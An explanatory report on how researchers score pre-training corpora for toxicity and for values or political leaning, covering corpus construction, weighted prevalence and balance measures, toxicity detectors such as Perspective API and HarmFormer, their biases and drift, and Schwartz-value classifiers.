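# Measuring toxicity and value balance in pre-training corpora, and selecting data by the result

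## Pre-training corpora, training stages and what "balance" means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns to do this from a pre-training corpus, a collection of text, mostly from the web, that can contain trillions of words. The corpus includes encyclopaedia articles, manuals and program code, but also insults, sermons, party programmes and stories about how AI systems behave. Researchers score each document either for toxicity (rude, hateful, threatening or sexually explicit language) or for values (what the text endorses or condemns), then combine the scores into a figure for the whole corpus. Developers can use the same scores to choose which documents to train on.

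What the figure means depends on how the developers built the corpus and on how often training uses each document.

### From web crawl to corpus

Pre-training corpora are usually built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) used everything in it from before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. A token, the field's unit for counting text, is a word or a fragment of one. The pages are HTML, with menus, buttons and layout code around the prose, so the first step is to extract the readable text. Replacing Common Crawl's own extracted text with the output of either of two stricter programs raised a small model's average benchmark score from 20.7 to about 24.

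*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives document counts for the later steps. It describes the data behind a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training corpora. The process began with 252.6 billion web documents. A blocklist removed spam and adult sites, simple rules removed pages that were too short, too long, repetitive or full of symbols, and a language classifier kept only English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Deduplication first deleted exact copies, which made up two thirds of the 38.8 billion, then near-copies, then long passages that recur across pages. This left 9.7 billion documents, less than 4% of the original number. An article copied by a thousand sites now counts once, so the corpus is closer to a collection of distinct texts than to a record of what people encounter online.

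Next, Li and colleagues filtered for quality, training a small, fast classifier to tell "good" documents from random web text and keeping the top-scoring 10%. Their good examples were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so "quality" here means resemblance to a helpful explanation. Using these examples raised their main benchmark average by 3.5 points compared with more conventional ones, such as a mix of Wikipedia, books and linked web pages. The filter may well alter the toxicity and political leaning of the corpus, although nobody designed it to do so. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, cite quality filters as a place where developers' values enter a model without anyone stating them.

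In the last step, mixing, developers add code, academic papers and encyclopaedias to the web text and set the proportions. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict benchmark results from the proportions, and picked the mixture with the best predicted average. Within the web text, this greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software. The procedure optimised for tasks such as question answering and coding, so any shift in value content was a by-product.

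Training then runs through the corpus token by token. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make that token slightly more likely next time. The loss does not depend on whether the text uses a word approvingly, so a slur in a court judgment and one in a comment thread both make the word more likely, each in its own kind of context. A long document also contributes more terms to the loss than a short one, which is why it is useful to count tokens as well as documents.

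### The training stages of OLMo 2

OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, is the running example here because its data are public at every stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training for the base model. The first, broad pre-training, takes 90 to 95% of the computation. Its corpus holds 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from a filtered set of web data that Li and colleagues released. The 13-billion-parameter version trained on 5 trillion tokens, so it went through the corpus about 1.3 times.

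Mid-training takes the remaining 5 to 10%. The task is still next-token prediction, but the size of each adjustment to the model shrinks steadily to zero and the text is chosen more carefully. About half is web text that passed stricter filters, and the rest is academic papers, encyclopaedia entries, questions with answers, instructions and a good deal of synthetic mathematics. This short stage can change a model a lot. It raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on a test of school arithmetic problems from 24.1 to 67.5. When Walsh and colleagues ran the same schedule of shrinking adjustments on the old, broad mix, the score on their development sample of that test did not rise, so the gain came from the new text, not the schedule.

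These two stages produce the base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from prompts paired with model answers. The 7B and 13B versions used 939,104 prompts. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that this stage keeps the next-token loss and changes only the format, to dialogue.

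Preference optimisation trains the model to make a "chosen" answer more likely relative to a "rejected" one. For about 378,000 prompts (13B version), Walsh and colleagues collected answers from a pool of 20 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The highest-rated answer became the chosen one, and another became the rejected one. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards the model only when a program verifies its answer, mostly in mathematics.

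Pre-training teaches a model to imitate an insult on a web page, but preference training teaches it to avoid the same insult when it appears in a rejected answer. Counting tokens is a reasonable start for pre-training and mid-training, and the notation below applies to those two stages.

### Manner, subject and stance

A score can describe a text's manner (how it is written), its subject (what it is about) or its stance (what it endorses or condemns). Toxicity is a property of manner.

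A history of slavery has a violent subject and a sober manner, and if it takes a stance, it most likely condemns slavery. A slur shouted in a comment thread has a toxic manner and a hostile stance but hardly any subject. An essay against slurs may repeat the same word several times to argue that nobody should use it. A list of forbidden words catches both the comment and the essay. A classifier for violent or racial subjects catches the history and the essay and may miss the comment. Only a measure of stance separates the comment from the essay. A courteous pamphlet arguing that some races are inferior passes any test of manner but has the worst stance of the four texts.

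Working pipelines include tools for measuring manner, subject and stance. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), lists word-list rules, such as the one used to build the older web corpus C4, and trained toxicity classifiers, both of which address manner. Ettinger and colleagues sort web pages by subject into 24 topics, including "Politics" and "Adult Content". Ceron and colleagues label documents by stance as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and they found documents of both leanings on the same subjects, such as climate policy.

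The neutral label used by Ceron and colleagues partly reflects a document's subject, because it covers both recipes, which have no political content, and political reporting that takes no evident side. They say they would have preferred to filter out non-political text first, but that no classifier was reliable enough. A check of the topics suggested that most of the neutral documents were not about politics, so "neutral" in such a count does not necessarily mean "even-handed".

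### Prevalence and balance

Write d for a document and s(d) for its score. In the simplest case s(d) is 1 if the document carries a label, such as "toxic", and 0 if it does not. The training weight of the document is

w(d) = tokens in d × number of passes,

where a pass is one complete use of the document in training. Xu and colleagues treat selection, reweighting and scheduling of data alike as ways to allocate a fixed budget of tokens over candidate examples, and w(d) records how much of the budget a document received. A document that the developers discard has weight zero.

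The weighted prevalence of a label is its share of the total weight:

P = Σ w(d) s(d) / Σ w(d), with both sums over all documents.

Balance needs two labels, for and against some proposition or side. If S is the total weight of supporting documents and O that of opposing ones, then

B = (S − O) / (S + O).

B runs from −1, when all the text with a stance opposes, to +1, when all of it supports. A value of +0.5 means three times as much support as opposition. B excludes text without a stance, so three supporting documents and one opposing document, all of equal weight, give +0.5 whether they sit in a corpus of ten documents or ten billion. If no text takes a stance, B is undefined. B is therefore of little use without the prevalence of the two labels. A B of zero doesn't imply moderation either, since equal amounts of propaganda for each side also produce it.

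The documents' weights matter as much as their labels. Suppose a corpus has ten documents and the proposition is that a city should ban cars from its centre. The quality filter discards two forum posts and a bus timetable, and the developers repeat a well-written essay four times.

| Document | Stance | Tokens | Passes | w(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | for | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Forum post | for | 400 | 0 | 0 |
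| Blog post | for | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Magazine essay | for | 1,600 | 4 | 6,400 |
| Trade association report | against | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Blog post | against | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| News report | none | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Recipe | none | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| Software manual | none | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Bus timetable | none | 200 | 0 | 0 |

The stance labels stay the same in all three of the following counts.

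| Unit of weight | S | O | Balance B | Prevalence of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4 | 2 | +0.33 | 40% |
| Tokens in the corpus | 3,000 | 6,000 | −0.33 | 21% |
| Tokens used in training | 7,000 | 6,000 | +0.08 | 37% |

Twice as many documents in the corpus favour the ban as oppose it, but the opposing documents contain twice as many tokens. The two sides are nearly equal in the text the model sees during training, and B would be −0.05 if the model had seen the essay three times instead of four.

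Real corpora have the same features. In OLMo 2's pre-training data, Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply more documents than the scientific archive arXiv (6.2 million against 4 million), but arXiv supplies more than five times as many tokens, because its papers average about 5,300 tokens and the Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents about 600. The number of passes also differs widely between sources. The largest mid-training mix that Walsh and colleagues prepared includes Wikipedia four times but only about a fifth of the filtered web text, so each Wikipedia token has roughly 19 times the weight of a token from the web text.

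For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues publish both the pool of cleaned text and the mix used for training. Code triples from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, while web text falls from 8.1 trillion to 4.5 trillion. Measuring the pool is therefore not the same as measuring the text the model learned from.

Even w(d) can be ambiguous. The final 13B version of OLMo 2 is an average of four models that went through mid-training separately, three on a mix of 100 billion tokens and one on a mix of 300 billion. The smaller mix had one pass over Wikipedia and the larger had four. One could average across the four models and count 1.75 passes, but that is a convention, and training this way may not have the same effect as 1.75 passes in a single run.

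### Three uses of the figure

A developer who wants to describe a corpus, for example in a model's documentation, needs the figure itself to be accurate. Errors in the scorer affect it directly, as does the choice to weight by documents or by tokens. A random sample is enough for this purpose. Ceron and colleagues drew samples of 100,000 and 200,000 documents from OLMo 2's pre-training data and found almost the same shares of left- and right-leaning text in both. This agreement shows that sampling error was small, but not that the classifier was accurate, since the same classifier labeled both samples. They also sampled uniformly over documents, so their results are shares of documents, not tokens.

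Comparing two corpora is more forgiving than measuring one, because an error that affects both equally may leave their order intact. If the error is unequal, as when a classifier does well on news articles and badly on chat, the scores may differ even where the corpora don't. Comparison is also stricter about units, because both corpora need the same scorer, the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the same definition of a document. That definition is hard to keep consistent across training stages. A web page is one document, but for the fine-tuning data, Ceron and colleagues had to join all the turns of a conversation into one.

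Data selection depends mainly on how individual documents rank, especially near the cut-off, and hardly at all on the overall level. Every document therefore needs a score. Scoring 9.7 billion documents would take too much compute with most large models, so Ettinger and colleagues compressed their topic classifier into a much simpler one. The scorer should also respond to content rather than surface features. Xu and colleagues report that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed one widely used quality classifier's classification of about 7% of them.

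Selecting data by a score also requires evidence that the score is related to how the trained model behaves. Li and colleagues chose their quality filter by training models on the data each candidate selected and testing those models. They found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in identifying good training data. A toxicity or value score therefore needs the same kind of test before anyone uses it to select data, even if it looks sensible to a reader.

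## Scoring documents for toxicity

Three kinds of detector produce toxicity scores: lists of forbidden words or web addresses, classifiers trained on human-labelled examples, and general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. They differ greatly in cost. They also use different definitions of toxicity, which is probably the main reason published rates of hateful text in Common Crawl differ by a factor of ten or more.

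Researchers test a detector against reference labels, which normally come from human readers. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are toxic according to those labels. Recall is the share of toxic documents that the detector flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are high.

### Word lists and address lists

The simplest detector checks every word of a page against a blocklist. It needs no training and gives a yes-or-no result, and one match is usually enough to flag the page. The builders of C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, removed every document that contained a blocklisted word, as *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) explains. Looking up words takes very little computation, so ordinary processors can check billions of pages.

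A longer list of banned words catches more toxic pages but also deletes more harmless ones. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes an English web corpus whose builders compiled 36,289 unsafe words and tried to leave out those that would delete many harmless pages. They then added two neural classifiers to catch what the list missed.

In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) built a search index that makes word-matching errors easy to inspect. The index covers 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text from the FineWeb-2 corpus. They also began to index an English selection from FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl. They then searched for slurs and insults from a dictionary, and for false claims.

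One of the slurs was "transtrender", used to accuse someone of pretending to be transgender. The top five results were a dictionary entry that uses the word as an insult, an article about the harm it does, a blog post about the people who use it, an appeal to stop using it, and a page from an investment company called Transtrend, which presumably appears because the index reduces words to their stems. A search for a German phrase meaning "shut your trap" returned a joke encyclopaedia and a shop that sells mugs with the phrase on them. Judging by the snippets, one of the top five pages for the exact phrase "vaccines cause autism" argues for the claim, one denies it, and three are about court cases over it.

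An index like this covers whole corpora, whereas most earlier studies covered samples. It answers most queries in well under a second, so a developer can use it to find every page with a particular slur. It doesn't give a toxicity rate, because the matching pages include some that aren't toxic, such as the appeals and the mugs.

Some builders filter pages by web address rather than by text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives two reasons: word lists such as C4's remove too many legal and medical pages, and classifiers tend to remove too much content from minorities. Its builders banned 4.6 million domains and scored other addresses by the words in them. FineWeb's builders also filtered by address, which *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) names as their measure against sexual and toxic content. An address list works well against pornography, much of which is on dedicated sites,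 but it lets through hateful or dangerous pages on ordinary sites.

### Classifiers trained on comments

Many toxicity classifiers learned from online comments that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, supplied with human labels for public competitions. One of these datasets has six labels: toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. *WanJuan-CC* merged the six into a single yes-or-no label and trained BERT, a neural network for classifying text, to predict it. A much simpler program, fastText, can learn from the same comments. It averages learned numbers for the words in a text and classifies the average, so it runs quickly on ordinary processors. But it largely ignores word order, so it has trouble telling an insult from a complaint about the insult.

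Jigsaw's labels are used more widely than the list of classifiers suggests. Detoxify, the most common open alternative to Jigsaw's own tool, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions. RefinedWeb used a related model, ToxicBERT, to find unusually toxic pages when choosing the words for its URL filter, so the judgements of Jigsaw's annotators had some influence even on a corpus filtered by URL alone.

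Jigsaw's own classifier, Perspective API, became the standard tool. It is an online service that takes a short text and returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with separate scores for insult, threat, profanity and other attributes. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to filter pre-training data in 29 of these papers and to evaluate language models in 61.

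Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. But Jigsaw told annotators that either condition was enough, as Hartmann and colleagues point out, so the training labels are broader than the definition. Jigsaw also scaled the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real corpus, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the pages with that score in a crawl are toxic. Users have to pick their own threshold, and different studies have used 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, often without reporting it.

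The service scores only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation, so a user who submits a whole web page gets a score only for its opening. The alternative is to split the page into pieces, score each one and keep the highest score, but then a long page has more chances of crossing the threshold than a short one.

Scoring a whole corpus with Perspective is impractical, even though the service is free and responds in about 100 milliseconds. At its peak, it handled 500 million requests a day from all its users. Pages in one FineWeb snapshot average about 4 kilobytes, or eight pieces of 500 characters. At that length and one request per piece, the 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication for Olmo 3 would need about 78 billion requests, equal to about five months of all Perspective's traffic at its peak.

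### Toxic pages and pages about harm

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) wanted to separate pages that promote harm from pages that only discuss it. Their taxonomy has five categories of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as health misinformation and conspiracy theories), sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. They rate each page as safe, topical or toxic in each category. A history of riots is topical, as are clinical guidelines on eating disorders. A page is toxic if it endorses terrorism, explains how to buy drugs on a hidden market, or romanticises suicide.

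The topical label records a page's subject, while the toxic label depends mostly on its stance. "Toxic" therefore covers much more than rudeness. A politely worded article that spreads false claims about vaccines is toxic in this scheme, but Perspective probably wouldn't give it a high score.

Mendu and colleagues wrote the Topical and Toxic Prompt (TTP) to apply the taxonomy using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt contains guidelines, a few worked examples and an instruction to reason before answering. GPT-4o receives the text of a page and returns a label for each category. The distinction between discussing harm and promoting it is set by the wording of the guidelines rather than by a numerical threshold.

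They tested the prompt on 491 web pages. To find enough harmful ones, they ran a deliberately broad prompt over a million random pages from Common Crawl, which left about 50,000 candidates. They sampled from these by topic and added some unrelated pages. Two in-house experts independently labelled every page, and their agreement was 0.77 (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

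The table gives precision, recall and F1 for the toxic label. The second test set is 1,680 short texts that OpenAI released for testing content moderation. Llama Guard is an open model from Meta for classifying harmful text.

| Detector | 491 web pages | 1,680 short texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.80 / 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.82 / 0.55 / 0.66 |
| Llama Guard 3, own categories | no result | 0.56 / 0.81 / 0.66 |
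| Llama Guard 3, with examples | no result | 0.64 / 0.78 / 0.70 |
| TTP on GPT-4o | 0.87 / 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.72 / 0.91 / 0.80 |
| TTP on Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 / 0.55 / 0.64 | no result |
| TTP on Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 / 0.23 / 0.35 | no result |
| HarmFormer | no result | 0.64 / 0.84 / 0.73 |

TTP on GPT-4o has the best F1 on both sets, but its margin on web pages probably overstates its advantage. Mendu and colleagues refined TTP's wording over several rounds to improve its results on this same collection. GPT-4o also picked the candidate pages, so the test may lack the kinds of harm it tends to overlook. Perspective's low recall partly reflects a difference in definition, since Jigsaw never trained it to find misinformation or drug guides.

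The same instructions work far less well on other models. With Gemma 2 27B, recall falls from 0.79 to 0.23. A figure from a prompted model therefore applies only to that prompt and that version of the model, and any replacement model needs a new test.

Accuracy also varies between categories. F1 is 0.88 for sexual content but only 0.67 for hate and violence. Mendu and colleagues attribute the lower score to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it, which the taxonomy was meant to separate from toxic pages. Precision for self-inflicted harm is 0.59, but the test set has only 12 toxic pages of this kind. The published figures are consistent with 10 correct detections, 2 misses and 7 false alarms, which are too few cases to say much about the category.

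Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, had already compared Perspective with GPT-3, using quickly written prompts and a benchmark designed to expose toxic language that detectors miss. They found troubling shortcomings in Perspective across several categories of toxicity.

### HarmFormer, a cheaper copy of the prompt

Running GPT-4o on billions of pages is too expensive, so Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to imitate it. They ran TTP on 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and trained HarmFormer on 258,000 of them, leaving out most of the safe ones. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters and takes up to 1,024 tokens of a page as input. It has a separate output for each of the five categories of harm, which classifies the page as safe, topical or toxic.

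Neither tool has a published figure for compute per document, but the model sizes allow a rough comparison. Gemma 2 27B has about 180 times as many parameters as HarmFormer, and compute per token grows roughly in proportion to parameter count. A prompted model must also process its instructions and write out its reasoning for every page.

On a test set of about 14,000 pages, HarmFormer has a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.85. The TTP prompt produced the reference labels for this test, so the 0.85 measures how well HarmFormer agrees with that prompt, including where the prompt is wrong. By category, F1 is 0.91 for sexual content, 0.61 for ideological harm and 0.51 for hate and violence. Most of its false alarms are again pages that report on harm. Its F1 of 0.73 on the short texts in the table above is a better guide to its accuracy, although that set has no long web pages.

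The training labels mattered much more than the choice of network. HateBERT, a hate speech classifier, has an F1 of 0.39 in its original form and 0.81 after training on the TTP labels. The final design scores four points higher than that. A developer with a different definition of toxicity would therefore need to relabel the training pages but could keep the same network.

### Published toxicity rates

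The labels for the 3 million pages also give a rate for each corpus, measured as a share of its documents. These rates come from TTP, not HarmFormer.

| Label | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
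| Toxic, total | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical, total | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The categories add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because a page can fall into several of them.

Surprisingly, FineWeb is almost as toxic as raw Common Crawl, despite its extensive filtering. The totals are close because sexual content is 1.3 percentage points lower in FineWeb, but the other four categories together are higher by the same amount.

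The fall is consistent with filtering by web address. The rise comes largely from the other material the builders removed. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another corpus built from FineWeb, lists FineWeb's other steps as language identification, rules against repetitive and low-quality text, and deduplication. Mendu and colleagues found a larger share of shopping sites in Common Crawl than in C4 or FineWeb, and a smaller share of news, health and law. Almost all shopping pages are harmless, so removing them raises the share of harmful pages among those that remain.

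Suppose a crawl has 1,000 pages, of which 20 are pornographic and another 20 are toxic in other ways. A filter removes 15 of the pornographic pages and 485 shop pages. The remaining 500 pages include 25 toxic ones, so the share of toxic pages rises from 4% to 5%, even though the filter removed more than a third of them.

A filter based on web addresses easily misses harmful text on ordinary sites. Mendu and colleagues' examples of toxic content include a page about induced vomiting on what appears to be a soundproofing site. Across the three corpora, extreme dieting and suicidal thoughts make up 91% of the self-inflicted category, which grows more than any other category in FineWeb.

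Labelling errors may account for part of the rise. TTP and HarmFormer both tend to misclassify reports of harm as promotion of it, and the share of topical pages is three times as high in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, which creates more opportunities for this error. Researchers can correct a rate for such errors only if they know how often the errors occur in the corpus itself, which they can't learn from a test set with a much higher share of harmful pages.

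Mendu and colleagues also attribute the toxicity left in C4 and FineWeb to imperfect keyword filters, which they say exclude pages with hateful and sexual keywords from both corpora. C4 did use a word list, but FineWeb's documentation mentions only the address filter as a measure against toxic content, so it would be wrong to read FineWeb's 3.9% as the result of a word list. C4 has about half that rate, but its word list can't explain the whole gap. Two thirds of the gap comes from self-inflicted harm, and a list of obscene words has little obvious bearing on diet advice. C4 also comes from a single month in 2019 and FineWeb from many snapshots, so the web may have changed between them.

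An older study shows how much the measured rate depends on the definition. In 2021 Luccioni and Viviano examined 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release, about 81 gigabytes. According to Altemir Marinas and colleagues, they found hate speech on 2 to 6% of pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%. The sexual rate is close to the 2.2% in the table, but the hate rate is 10 to 30 times the table's 0.2%. Mendu and colleagues describe Luccioni and Viviano's method as keyword heuristics, while TTP counts only pages that promote hatred or violence. Adding the topical pages on hate and violence raises the newer figure only to 1.4%. People and programs seem to classify pornography fairly consistently, and hate much less so.

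### Errors that depend on the speaker and the language

Random mistakes by a toxicity detector make the measured rate noisy. If the detector makes more mistakes about some groups than others, filtering with it also changes whose text remains in the corpus. In early tests of Perspective, Jigsaw found that it scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because the sentence names an identity. Jigsaw published the failure and ran a public competition to reduce it.

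Hartmann and colleagues collect later evidence of the same type. Both Perspective and academic classifiers flag African-American English too often. They also flag slurs that members of a group use among themselves, and they label counter-speech (replies that oppose hate) as hateful. They often miss implied hate. Perspective receives no information about who is speaking, to whom, or in reply to what, so it gives the same words the same score in an attack and in a quotation of that attack.

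Writers can also evade toxicity scoring. *Toxic Bias* (2023) cites work which found that replacing plain words with well-known antisemitic code words substantially lowered Perspective's scores. It also cites work which found that sentences with the same meaning but different word order received different scores.

In the same paper, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues examined several datasets and found that Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A developer who applied one threshold to a multilingual corpus would therefore remove too much German. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive word scored 0.10 in Hindi and its English equivalent scored 0.97, so a single threshold would also leave a good deal of Hindi abuse in place. Outsiders cannot trace the cause of these differences because Jigsaw has not documented who the annotators were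 or which texts they labelled.

If developers use the same detector to filter the training data and to test the finished model, the test will miss the detector's errors. For example, a filter that wrongly removes text in a dialect produces a model that rarely writes in that dialect, and the model then gets a low toxicity score from the same detector. Hartmann and colleagues find this circularity in much of the work that uses Perspective.

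The benchmark that Mendu and colleagues built for language models has a milder version of this problem. They used TTP both to find 10,376 web snippets and to label the continuations that six base models wrote from the snippets' openings. TTP labelled about 27% of the continuations toxic, and 76% where the opening was already toxic. In those cases it labelled the opening and the continuation together, so part of the 76% may reflect the opening alone. In the published version of *Towards Safer Pretraining*, a continuation that praises a doctor for taking time to explain things is also labelled "toxic", apparently by mistake.

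### The drift and closure of Perspective API

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and did not announce every change. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used collection of about 100,000 web sentences. Its creators had scored the sentences by September 2020 and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the sentences in February 2023.

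| Threshold | At or above it, 2020 scores | At or above it, 2023 scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 5% |

Between 5% and 75% of the same, unchanged text counts as toxic, depending on the threshold and the year it was scored. The collection splits each sentence into an opening, which researchers give to a language model, and an ending. The number of openings scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 openings lost the toxic label and 232 gained it.

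The shift was uneven, so it changed how models ranked against each other. HELM, a public comparison of language models from Stanford University, used Perspective to score 37 models' continuations of these openings. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs in April 2023, when HELM was about six months old. Thirteen models got different toxicity scores and 24 changed rank, with one OpenAI model moving from 35th place to 23rd. The scores of the most recently added models did not change, so the old ranking partly reflected when each model had joined HELM.

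The same applies to corpora. If one team scored its corpus in 2020 and another scored a different corpus in 2023, the difference between their rates reflects a change in the detector as well as a difference in the text. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score and rescoring all the text in a comparison at the same time.

Soon nobody will be able to use Perspective to follow the second piece of advice. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that the service will remain active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access and for larger quotas in February 2026, so only teams that already have access can still use Perspective.

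After the closure, researchers cannot repeat or check old Perspective scores, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built on Perspective become irreproducible. They have published its scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets as a fixed reference. Developers can run a new detector on the same snippets to see where it differs from Perspective. However, the snippets come from toxicity datasets and benchmarks, so they show little about how the two would differ on long web pages.

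Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to use the archive only for historical comparison. For new work they recommend human labels where possible, or classifiers with public parameters and fixed version numbers. They found no existing classifier that has both a fixed version and a clear definition of what it measures and where that definition stops applying. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the service's name. Models such as Llama Guard take their definition from a prompt, and users seldom track prompt versions.

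Existing Perspective toxicity rates for pre-training corpora will remain on record, but nobody will be able to produce them for new text. To compare an older corpus with a newer one, researchers will have to rescore both with a single fixed detector, which is possible only if the older text is still available.

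## Scoring documents for values and political leaning

A value classifier requires a list of things that a text could endorse or condemn, which is more elaborate than the definition of toxic text that a toxicity detector requires. Researchers mostly take that list from psychology or political science. The available schemes classify the same text quite differently, and their classifiers make more mistakes than the better toxicity detectors.

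### Schwartz values, moral foundations and the left-right axis

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defined values as goals that people hold across situations and that guide their lives. He published a list of 10 values in 1992 and, with colleagues, a refined list of 19 in 2012. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement of the 19 to a colour wheel. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides are in tension. The values around the circle form four higher-order groups.

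| Higher-order group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-directed thought, self-directed action, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, dominance, resources |
| Conservation | personal security, societal security, tradition, rule conformity, interpersonal conformity |
| Self-transcendence | caring, dependability, universal concern, preservation of nature, tolerance |

The remaining three, hedonism, face (a person's public image) and humility, lie near the borders between groups.

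Moral foundations theory has a shorter list of moral intuitions, each with a virtue and a matching vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation. The left-right axis is a single dimension. Ceron and colleagues concede that it simplifies ideology but use it because it is a standard tool for analysing political text at scale.

An invented passage reads, "The factory has been poisoning the river where our grandparents fished. The council should make its owners pay for the clean-up." An annotator might label it as follows.

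| Scheme | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz values | preservation of nature, perhaps tradition | The writer wants a clean river and mentions the grandparents |
| Moral foundations | care/harm, fairness/cheating | Poisoning does harm, and those who did it should pay |
| Left-right | left | The writer wants a public authority to restrain a business |

The last label is the least certain, because a conservative local newspaper could easily print the same words. The labels also don't determine one another. For example, a corpus that scores high on tradition may lean left or right.

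### Classifiers for the 19 values

Word lists are again the simplest tools. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary assigns words to foundations, and a program counts how often those words occur in a text. Such a program would treat "poisoning" the same way in the passage above and in a toxicology manual. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) cites work on political tweets in which neural classifiers did better than word lists but still had trouble with subtle or implied moral language.

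Yeste and Rosso used the dataset from ValueEval'24, a public competition in detecting Schwartz values. The dataset contains 74,231 sentences from news articles and party manifestos. About 14% come from English texts, and the organisers machine-translated the rest from eight other languages. Human annotators marked the values in each sentence. In their guidelines, "We need to do more to protect the environment" counts as preservation of nature, and "We should be happy and satisfied with what we have" counts as humility.

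Yeste and Rosso built a classifier by training DeBERTa, a medium-sized neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. A final layer converts the numbers into 19 probabilities, one for each value. Training adjusts the network to fit these probabilities to the annotators' labels. The classifier assigns every value whose probability exceeds a threshold. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the 19 values, so a rare value counts as much as a common one.

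| Classifier | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa, threshold 0.5 | 0.282 |
| DeBERTa, threshold tuned on separate data | 0.315 |
| Three DeBERTa variants combined | 0.332 |
| Gemma 2 9B, best prompt | 0.238 |
| Two Gemma 2 9B variants combined | 0.277 |

The best official English entry in the competition scored about 0.28. Most of the later improvement comes from lowering the threshold to around 0.3, because the network rarely gives an uncommon value a probability above one half. Societal security occurs in 8 to 9% of the sentences, but humility and tolerance in less than 3%. Lowering the threshold also labels more sentences, so the measured prevalence of a value depends on a threshold that Yeste and Rosso chose to maximise F1, which may not give the right prevalence.

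The general-purpose language models in the comparison, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters, did worse. Their scores also varied with the prompt. Ministral 8B scored between 0.087 and 0.177 on the validation data across four prompt styles.

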